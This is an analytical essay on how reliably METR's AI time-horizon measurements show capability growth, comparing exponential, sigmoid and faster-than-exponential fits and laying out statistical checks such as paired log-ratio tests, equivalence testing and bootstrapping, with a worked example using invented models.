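Some errors could be larger for newer models and make progress look too slow. The most discussed is under-elicitation, where the test set-up fails to bring out what a model can do. A new model may work best with software, instructions or a computing budget that METR has not yet tuned for it. To limit this, METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, uses the results to choose the surrounding software, and checks afterwards whether the model ran out of tokens.

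The error could be larger for newer models if they perform better with their developers' own coding tools, which companies now train them to use. Nikola Jurkovic measured horizons for METR with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in place of METR's own software. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the results did not differ significantly, which is evidence against a large gain that METR's software misses.

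METR's change of evaluation software in January 2026 provides another test. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. A line fitted to the changes for all five models METR compared rises by about 0.5 doublings a year, as one would expect if the old software had held newer models back. But about half of that slope depends on GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, and only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores. The software also made almost no difference on the new tasks, so the comparison gives little support for a drift in either direction.

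Developers may also hold back particular skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of METR's tasks of 1 to 2 hours but none of the six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, most of which were hacking contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, its 59-minute horizon understated its ability at other software work. Growth would look too fast if a developer lifted such a restriction in a later model, and too slow if it tightened one.

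## How far does the growth rate depend on the curve and the period chosen?

The claim that errors in the level don't affect the growth rate assumes a single growth rate. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox writes that it doesn't matter whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, because policymakers should watch the slope. But Fox adds that METR's chart seems to contain two trends, with a doubling time of about 7 months at first and about 3.5 months from some point in 2024, so policymakers still have to decide which slope to watch. The gap between 12 and 16 hours is 0.4 doublings, or at most three months of growth. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which is 27 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

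### Different starting dates

METR's estimates from January 2026 show how much the growth rate depends on the starting date. The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Growth rate (doublings a year) | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 | 1.9 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 (95% interval 107 to 161) | 2.8 | September 2027 |
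| Since 2024 | 89 | 4.1 | February 2027 |

The split persists in later data. Dror Poleg's chart, based on a METR results file with 26 models up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

A longer period gives a steadier estimate. If developers release frontier models at a constant pace, the standard deviation of the slope falls with the length of the period to the power of 1.5, so chance errors matter about five times less over six years than over two. But if the pace changed along the way, the long fit mixes the old rate with the new one. For models spread evenly over the period,

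fitted rate = old rate + (1 − s)²(1 + 2s) × (new rate − old rate)

where s is the share of the period that came before the change. Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5 after four years out of six. The new rate then gets a weight of only 26%, and the fitted doubling time is 5.6 months. The line also ends 1.5 doublings too low, at about a third of the newest model's horizon, so a forecast based on it is late for two reasons.

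A METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached nearly 12 hours in February, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview. METR measures horizons this long least reliably, but even a large correction would leave them ahead of the old trend.

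The faster rate may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. While that share is small, a developer can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning at little extra cost, but after that this spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

A single jump in ability can also look like a lasting change in the growth rate. In November 2026 METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the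 public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the growth rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The result also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

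### Four curves through the same data

METR's success curves don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Other growth curves may fit the same data just as well. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested four of them on the results from the 228-task suite.

Moss fitted every pass and failure in a single step. In his model, the chance of success depends on the difference between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of human completion time, and ability is a function of release date. The time horizon grows exponentially if ability rises in a straight line, and faster than exponentially if ability curves upwards. The dates below are for a 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures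 Project, which uses it for fully automated coding.

| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
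| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves predicted left-out results about equally well. Their scores differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Yet the linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month threshold 10 months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart. The thresholds are 10.5 doublings apart, and each doubling takes an average of 4.4 months on the linear curve and 2.4 months on the quadratic one.

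METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of these curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years well. They guessed that a straight line and a power law curving slightly upwards would fit the whole range best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data from both suites, and their scores differed even less, by at most about 3 points. The older models put a kink in the series that no smooth curve fits well. He thinks two straight lines meeting around the release of OpenAI's o1 would fit METR's original chart better than one, but he didn't test this because the calculations take so long. He also prefers to forecast from the newer data alone.

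METR's reply was reasonable but inconclusive. A longer history helps to choose between curves only if one process produced the whole series, and the kink is a reason to doubt that.

The power law could have curved either way, and the fit favoured faster-than-exponential growth over slower-than-exponential growth. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start. He notes that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

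### A sigmoid that had already turned

Kwa and colleagues considered a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off. They found that its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted their argument under the title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

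They used METR's published results for 15 frontier models on the first suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their simplest curve is

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where h is the 50% horizon and γ is the ceiling. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the sigmoid, which has an extra parameter and was chosen to minimise exactly this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that they tested the curves on the same data they fitted them to.

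A second model separates a base model's ability from the reasoning that developers added from o1 onwards:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning follow separate sigmoids, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. The resulting curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

They also prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially and eventually levels off. In between, the growth rate falls as each component flattens out and stops contributing. But METR's growth rate rose in 2024. The fitted model can allow for this rise because reasoning starts only with o1, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

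Later measurements contradict the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 at 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the data, and METR measured it at 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours, on the same suite, with a confidence interval that included the ceiling. The estimates of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview are much harder to reconcile with that ceiling, even though the newer suite gave some models longer horizons.

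The two-part model does little better. METR's original trend reaches about 4 hours in July 2026 and 167 hours in mid-2029. A curve that follows this trend until July 2026 and then flattens stays far below what METR had measured by May. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is also evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though the tasks are different.

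Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the sigmoid paper as its main example of predicting a plateau too early, because the next model's result was far above the curve. According to the essay, every exponential ends eventually, but not necessarily at the time someone analyses it. For instance, solar power forecasters predicted year after year that growth was about to level off.

The essay suggests using Lindy's Law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. AI had been improving rapidly for seven years, so the chance of the trend ending within two more would be 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But this result also depends on the starting date. If the faster trend that began in 2024 counts as a new process, it had lasted about two years, and its chance of ending within two more would be 50%.

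Ge and colleagues' broader point, that the data can't rule out a plateau, holds up better than their date for it. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate is

growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, and the curve is 10% below the exponential. METR's error bars are much wider than that, so a ceiling at ten times today's horizons couldn't be detected. Moss's saturating curve also fits about as well as the others. The authors call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

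### Arguments for faster-than-exponential growth

In his January post for METR, Kwa says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. An AI that could do anything a person can do would have no task length at which it usually failed. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point to become infinite.

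Another argument, reported in a post by Benjamin Todd, is that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too. A commenter who had come to doubt this pointed out that junior developers can handle multi-week features well without being as good as senior developers at guiding a project for years. The commenter accepted that the horizon must become infinite if AI can do tasks that no human can, but thought this reflected the measure more than skill and didn't indicate when it would happen.

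AI could also speed up its own development. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

None of this means that growth must become infinite by a particular date. In a common model of self-improvement, ability A grows at the rate k × A^r. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is larger, A becomes infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which each round of improvement takes some time. It shows that if that time can't shrink towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In such models, returns over a finite period can't show whether an explosion will follow. The paper also argues that METR's time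 horizon is a poor measure for this purpose, because it can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not.

Kwa's main concern is that the forecast depends so much on the exact amount of acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and he says there is little data on that parameter.

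A simplified calculation shows why. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then L doublings take

d × (1 − r^L) / (1 − r) months

Going from 320 minutes to 125 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 15.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the total time depends heavily on r.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a 125-year horizon (months) |
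|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 32 |
| 5% less | 44 |
| The same time | 62 |
| 5% more | 91 |
| 10% more | 136 |

If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.1 after five doublings. With only a handful of models, that is hard to distinguish from a constant doubling time, but over 15.5 doublings it brings the projected date forward by a year and a half.

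### Level errors on a curved trend

A level shift doesn't change the growth rate at any date, whatever the curve, and it doesn't move a sigmoid's inflection date. But it delays the forecast date by the same amount for every threshold only if growth is exponential.

Suppose METR's horizons are too long by a factor of c, an error of e = log₂ c doublings, and the threshold is in true hours. L is the number of doublings that seem to remain before the horizon reaches the threshold.

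- With a constant growth rate g, the delay is e/g.
- If the growth rate starts at g and rises by q every year, the delay is (√(g² + 2q(L + e)) − √(g² + 2qL))/q. It shrinks as the threshold gets further away.
- If each doubling takes r times as long as the last, with r below 1, the delay is d × r^L × (1 − r^e)/(1 − r). This shrinks faster still.
- On a sigmoid with ceiling K and early growth of δ a year in natural logarithms, the delay to a threshold H is ln(c(K − H)/(K − cH))/δ. If cH is K or more, the true horizon never gets there.

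The table shows the effect of a tenfold error on curves that all start with a measured horizon of 1 hour and a doubling time of about 4 months.

| Curve | Forecast for 167 hours (months) | Extra delay (months) | Forecast for 125 years (months) | Extra delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 30 | 13 | 72 | 13 |
| One more doubling a year, every year | 23 | 8 | 44 | 6 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 22 | 5 | 34 | 2 |
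| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 31 | Never arrives | Never arrives | – |

If the measured horizons are ten times too long, the sigmoid's ceiling is 100 hours instead of 1,000, so the curve never reaches 167 hours. If they are five times too long, the sigmoid reaches 167 hours 19 months later, compared with a delay of 9 months on an exponential.

Errors in the level therefore matter least to someone who expects growth to accelerate and most to someone who expects a plateau.

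### Compared with measurement errors

The period chosen changes the growth rate more than most of the measurement problems that critics have raised.

| Change | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in human completion times (ErnestScribbler) | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |
| METR's correction for noise in task lengths, recent models | Up to about 13% slower |
| New task suite, models since 2023 | 26% faster |
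| Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 | 50% faster |
| Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 | About 120% faster |

If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, correcting them would delay the linear forecast by 14 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. His linear and quadratic dates for a 125-year horizon are 31 months apart, and the horizons would have to be about 150 times too long to cause a delay of that size. His dates for a one-month horizon are only 10 months apart, which a fivefold error would match. The choice of curve therefore matters most for distant thresholds, while measurement errors can matter just as much for nearby ones.

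Measurement errors also affect which curve seems right, and the curve determines how much an error changes the growth rate. In the earlier example of 12 models over two years, doubling the newest model's horizon adds 0.21 doublings a year to the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms. It adds 1.04 doublings a year to the growth rate at the end of a quadratic fitted to the same data, and the forecast depends on that final rate. METR's 36% noise correction to Opus 4.6, if applied to the newest of these models, would lower the straight line's slope by 0.14 doublings a year and the quadratic's final growth rate by 0.67.

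## How can one test whether a trend survives a change of measurement?

When two measures of AI capability disagree, analysts usually fit a trend to each and compare the doubling times. It is better to start with the ratio between the two measurements of each model, because anything that makes a model look strong or weak on both measures then cancels out. The test has four steps:

1. Decide, before looking at the results, how large a difference in growth rate would matter.
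2. Score the same models under both measures, and leave out any model that has no horizon under one of them.
3. For each model, take log₂(horizon on the new measure / horizon on the old one).
4. Fit a straight line to these log ratios by release date, counting dates from the average date:

log₂(new / old) = a + b × (date − average date)

The intercept a estimates the level shift, in doublings, and the slope b estimates the difference in growth rates, in doublings a year. By the covariance formula, b equals the growth rate fitted to the new measure minus the one fitted to the old measure.

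### Eight models measured two ways

Suppose that a program and a panel of expert reviewers each judge the work of eight invented models, released half a year apart.

| Release | Horizon by program (minutes) | Horizon by reviewers (minutes) | log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| July 2022 | 4 | 0.5 | −3 |
| January 2023 | 16 | 8 | −1 |
| July 2023 | 16 | 4 | −2 |
| January 2024 | 32 | 4 | −3 |
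| July 2024 | 128 | 64 | −1 |
| January 2025 | 128 | 16 | −3 |
| July 2025 | 512 | 128 | −2 |

The average log ratio is −2, so the reviewers' horizons are typically a quarter as long as the program's. Multiplying each log ratio by its distance in years from the average date and adding the results gives −2.0. Dividing that by the sum of the squared distances, 10.5, gives a slope of −0.19. The program's horizons grow by 2.0 doublings a year and the reviewers' by 1.81, so they double every 6.0 and 6.6 months respectively.

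The log ratios scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.97 doublings. The standard error is therefore 0.30 for the slope (0.97/√10.5) and 0.34 for the intercept (0.97/√8). With eight models and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift (doublings) | −2.00 | −2.84 to −1.16 |
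| Difference in growth rate (doublings a year) | −0.19 | −0.92 to 0.54 |

The level shift is clear, since even at the lower end of the interval the program's horizons are more than twice as long as the reviewers'. The growth rates could be equal or could differ considerably. The paired test gives a standard error of 0.30 for their difference. Fitting the two trends separately and treating their errors as independent would give 0.50, because that method ignores the fact that models below the trend by one standard are mostly below it by the other too.

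The test also works on real data. Kwa and colleagues scored six models on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. The growth rates on the two benchmarks differ by 2.9 doublings a year, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.1. Six models were enough to detect this difference because it was so large.

The paired test can't detect an error that both measures share. If newer models have trained on the tasks, the program and the reviewers may both overrate them, and the ratio will stay the same. Plotting the log ratios also helps, because a straight line can hide a sudden drop among the newest models.

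### A non-significant slope

The slope of −0.19 is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.55), but this does not show that the growth rates are equal. If the program's rate of 2.0 is right, the interval includes doubling times for the reviewers from 4.7 to 11.1 months. Going from a horizon of 1 hour to one of 167 hours would take under three years with the shortest doubling time and nearly seven with the longest.

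A significance test assumes that the difference is zero and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes the opposite. In *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020), the null hypothesis is that the effect lies outside a range from −Δ to Δ, where Δ is the smallest effect that matters. The analyst can claim equivalence only by rejecting that hypothesis. (The same paper warns that a margin in standardised units needs a special test. Doublings a year are a natural unit, so the ordinary one will do here.)

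The margin, Δ, should depend on how the forecast will be used. Suppose the horizon is now 1 hour and the estimated growth rate is 2 doublings a year. If the true rate is 0.5 lower, the horizon will reach 167 hours about 15 months later than forecast, and if it is 0.5 higher, about 9 months earlier. A forecaster who can accept errors of that size can set Δ at 0.5 doublings a year.

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, credits to Schuirmann (1987) and Lakens (2017). The procedure succeeds if the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its side. For the eight models, the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.39. The lower end is below −0.5, so the test fails. These data show neither that the growth rates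 differ nor that they are practically the same.

*Replication of "null results"* (2023) gives a formula for the p-value. With an estimate b and a standard error SE, it is the larger of

Φ((b − Δ)/SE) and 1 − Φ((b + Δ)/SE)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the larger value is 0.15, or 0.17 with the t distribution, which is more suitable for eight models. Either is well above 0.05.

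The same paper recommends repeating the test with other margins. The smallest margin that the eight models would pass is 0.77 doublings a year, but it would be wrong to adopt that figure afterwards and call the rates equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of version changes in language models that grade answers, treats such a margin only as a bound: the data rule out differences at least that large. It adds that smaller effects may still accumulate. Differences in growth rate do accumulate. A difference of 0.3 doublings a year would count as negligible under a margin of 0.5, but after four years it would make one measure 2.3 times as long relative to the other.

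### How many models it takes

Before collecting data, an analyst can calculate how precise the slope will be. For n models spread evenly over T years,

SE(b) = (s / T) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

where s is the scatter of the log ratios in doublings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses the rule that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes a scatter of one doubling.

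| Models | Period (years) | Standard error (doublings a year) | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The top row of the table has five models, the same number as METR's comparison between automated tests and maintainers' verdicts. An estimate from five models is less precise than the table suggests, because the analyst also has to estimate the scatter from them. The 95% interval then extends 3.2 standard errors, or about 3.1 doublings a year, in either direction. METR's growth rate since 2023 is only 2.8 doublings a year, so a comparison that small could miss a complete halt in progress on one of the measures.

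A longer period improves the precision of the fitted slope more than extra models do. Five models over four years give a more precise slope than 20 models over 1.3 years. If there is money for a few more evaluations, the oldest models that still run are therefore the best choice. More tasks per model also reduce the scatter that comes from chance in the choice of tasks, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

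Showing that two growth rates are equivalent takes slightly more data than detecting a difference between them. If the two rates are equal, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. With 20 models over four years and a margin of 0.5, the chance of passing is about two in three.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

The standard error of the paired slope reflects scatter between models. It leaves out the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be chosen, which affects every model at once. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling the data many times, repeating the analysis on each resample and recording how much the result varies.

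METR's bootstrap draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of pairs of AI and task, the AI passed every time or failed every time. If attempts had been independent, the type of curve METR uses would have predicted about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tasks would, and a bootstrap that resampled only the attempts would give intervals that are much too narrow.

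To estimate the uncertainty in a growth rate, one has to apply each draw of tasks to all the models, so that an easy draw lengthens every horizon together. In its March 2026 review, METR calculated each model's interval independently, which is fine for judging one model. But a reader who fits the steepest and flattest lines through those error bars will greatly overestimate the uncertainty in the slope. A paired comparison of two measures should likewise use the same tasks for both in each draw.

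The resulting interval estimates only how much the slope might have differed if METR had drawn other tasks from the same kind of pool. The human completion times, the shape of the success curve and the list of models stay fixed in every draw. METR's tasks may also differ from real work in ways that redrawing them can't reveal.

The bootstrap in *The Customer Is the Builder* holds the tasks fixed. The one in METR's maintainer study resamples the code changes but not the models, and it treats the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions as exact, though that rate comes from only 47 solutions. An error in the 68% would have little effect on the growth rate, because it would multiply every model's acceptance rate by the same factor.

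Kwa and colleagues varied one thing at a time. In separate runs, they resampled the tasks, the attempts or the models, changed the statistical settings, or added noise to the human times. Comparing the runs shows which source of uncertainty affects the forecast most. But adding noise to the times can't remove the bias caused by noise already in them, so METR turned to SIMEX.

### Leaving out data

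A simpler check is to drop part of the data and refit. Leaving out each of the eight invented models in turn gives slopes between −0.39 and exactly 0, which comes from dropping the oldest model. That result does not by itself show that the oldest model explains the whole difference in growth rates.

If the scatter is the same for all models, the expected size of the change is

SE(change) = √(SE(subset)² − SE(full)²)

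The slope's standard error is about 0.30 with the oldest model and 0.37 without it, calculated with the original scatter. The change in slope should therefore have a standard error of about 0.21, so chance could easily produce the observed change of 0.19. The formula also implies that a subset containing most of the data will nearly always give a similar slope, so agreement between the two slopes is weak evidence that the trend is robust.

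*Think Fast* left out each model in turn, did the same with each benchmark, and in one run added long agentic tasks. Adding those tasks cut the doubling time by about 50 days, to 319. The paper calls the trend robust, and the change is small compared with the uncertainty. But the interval around that estimate is 155 to 612 days, or 0.6 to 2.4 doublings a year, so the growth rate is imprecise even though it held steady under these checks.

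Dropping tasks shows whether a few of them are responsible for the result, but it can't reveal a fault that all the tasks share. METR's test of success curves on left-out task families can help an analyst choose a curve, but it doesn't directly measure growth, and it checks predictions only on METR's kind of task.

Leaving a period out of the fit comes closest to testing the forecast itself. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits the trend to models released before coding agents took off and compares its predictions with the later measurements. This can show that a trend has already broken, but according to the paper, it can't confirm that the forecast will hold in the future.

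### Refitting under many defensible choices

Every doubling time depends on choices that another competent analyst might have made differently. A multiverse analysis, or specification-curve analysis, systematically tests how much those choices affect the result. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, refits the trend under every combination and reports all the slopes. For example, three success curves, two ways of weighting task families, two starting years and the option to include or exclude public tasks make 24 combinations.

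Kwa and colleagues tried many changes, mostly one at a time. They used different weights for task families, dropped RE-Bench, replaced release dates with estimated training dates, and gave models partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. Partial credit nearly doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to almost 2 hours. They think it probably also makes the slope too steep, because METR's longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores, and averaging half marks is easier than matching a human half the time. Partial credit is therefore less defensible than the other changes, and an analyst who includes it should say so.

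The analysis has to report the slope of the trend under each measurement. METR's March review gives horizons for 20 models under each of its alternative curves but focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. Dropping the family weights or the single-step actions changed horizons by less than 10%. The growth rate stays the same if the horizons of older and newer models changed by the same proportion. To find out how much it moves, a reader would have to fit a trend to the horizons from each curve.

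METR's study of Anthropic shows how much the choice of method can add to the uncertainty of an estimate. The French technology writer Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimated 1.9-fold acceleration varies with the method by even more than its 95% interval suggests. According to Infobae, METR put the plausible range for the company's overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models.

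Comparing the 24 slopes shows which choice the result depends on, and therefore where further evidence would be most useful. The spread of slopes is not a confidence interval, because all 24 fits use the same passes and failures and can agree closely while all being wrong by chance. It also means little that, say, 20 of 24 slopes fall below some value, since an analyst can change that count by adding near-copies of one option.

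### A joint model

METR estimates task lengths, then horizons, then the growth rate, and each step treats the result of the previous one as exact. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information and suggest fitting everything at once. A joint model of that kind could have these parts:

- log recorded time = log true time + timing error
- difficulty = f(log true time) + family effect + task effect
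- chance of success = σ(β × (ability − difficulty))
- ability = a + g × release date + model effect

The timing error would be larger for tasks with few human attempts, and larger still where a researcher only estimated the time. Fitting the model would produce many combinations of true times, difficulties and abilities that are consistent with the data. The range of g across those combinations would reflect uncertainty about task lengths, which METR's bootstrap leaves out. If f is a straight line, g converts directly into doublings of the horizon.

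Existing models each include part of this. Nguyen and Fithian estimate f and the difficulty of every task, but they assume the human times are well measured and don't use release dates in the fit. Moss includes the dates but also treats the human times as exact, so his 95% interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, is too narrow. The public data give only an average time per task, not the individual attempts, and Moss thinks a model of timing error built on those averages would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

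METR could do better because it has the individual times. But a joint model can only account for the kinds of error its author includes in it. It couldn't detect, for example, that everyone METR timed was especially slow on long tasks.

### Linking an old task suite to a new one

As models improve, they come to complete most of the tasks in a suite, and developers such as METR then add longer ones. If an analyst simply joins time horizons from the new suite to those from the old one, any difference between the suites will look like a change in the growth rate. Educational testers have the same problem when they replace an exam, and one of their solutions is to have some people take both versions.

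The equivalent for AI is to run a group of linking models on both suites and fit

log₂(horizon on new suite) = c + k × log₂(horizon on old suite)

If k is 1, horizons on the two suites differ by a constant factor, and adding c to the old log horizons puts them on the new scale. If k is 1.2, converting the old series raises its growth rate by a fifth. The equivalence test is useful again when few models link the suites, because an estimate of k can be far from 1 without differing significantly from it.

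Error in c also affects the fitted growth rate. With three linking models and a scatter of half a doubling, c has a standard error of about 0.29 doublings even if k is known to be 1. If the changeover comes halfway through the series, an error of that size adds a jump there, which changes the slope by 0.07 doublings a year in a six-year series or 0.22 in a two-year one. With 12 linking models, the standard error and its effect on the slope are half as large.

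The linking models' horizons also need to span the range that the analyst wants to convert. The models METR ran on both its suites had horizons between 4 minutes and 5 hours, so an analyst can't use them to convert a horizon of 2 seconds, or to find ranges beyond 30 hours where difficulty barely rises or rises steeply with task length. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which would show such ranges once some models start to pass the new tasks.

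Old models also become unavailable. By the time METR measured GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI no longer offered the original versions, so METR tested OpenAI's closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. A benchmark developer who wants to link suites later should keep detailed results for every model and run the new tasks on old models before they are withdrawn.

### Measures with independent errors

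Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when they have less in common. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, estimated each AI's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, their estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This suggests that METR's trend doesn't depend much on the conversion into human time. But both sets of numbers come from the same AIs attempting the same tasks, so contamination or faulty scoring would affect them equally.

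A good second measure would use different tasks that developers can't train for, completion times from different people, and a different way of judging success. If its growth rate matched METR's, drift in METR's series could explain the match only if an unrelated error in the second measure happened to drift at the same speed.

If the two rates differ, comparing them can't show which measure is wrong, but a third measure may help. Suppose three measures give growth rates of 3, 1.5 and 1.6 doublings a year. The first is the most likely to be wrong, unless the other two share a fault, such as a computing limit that holds back the newest models.

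Even a suitable second measure must be tracked for long enough to show whether the growth rates differ. Naam's claim that benchmark forecasts are pulling away from real work inside AI companies rests on about four months of data. With five models over four months and a scatter of one doubling, the difference in growth rates has a standard error of 3.8 doublings a year. The same comparison over two years would reduce that to about 0.6.
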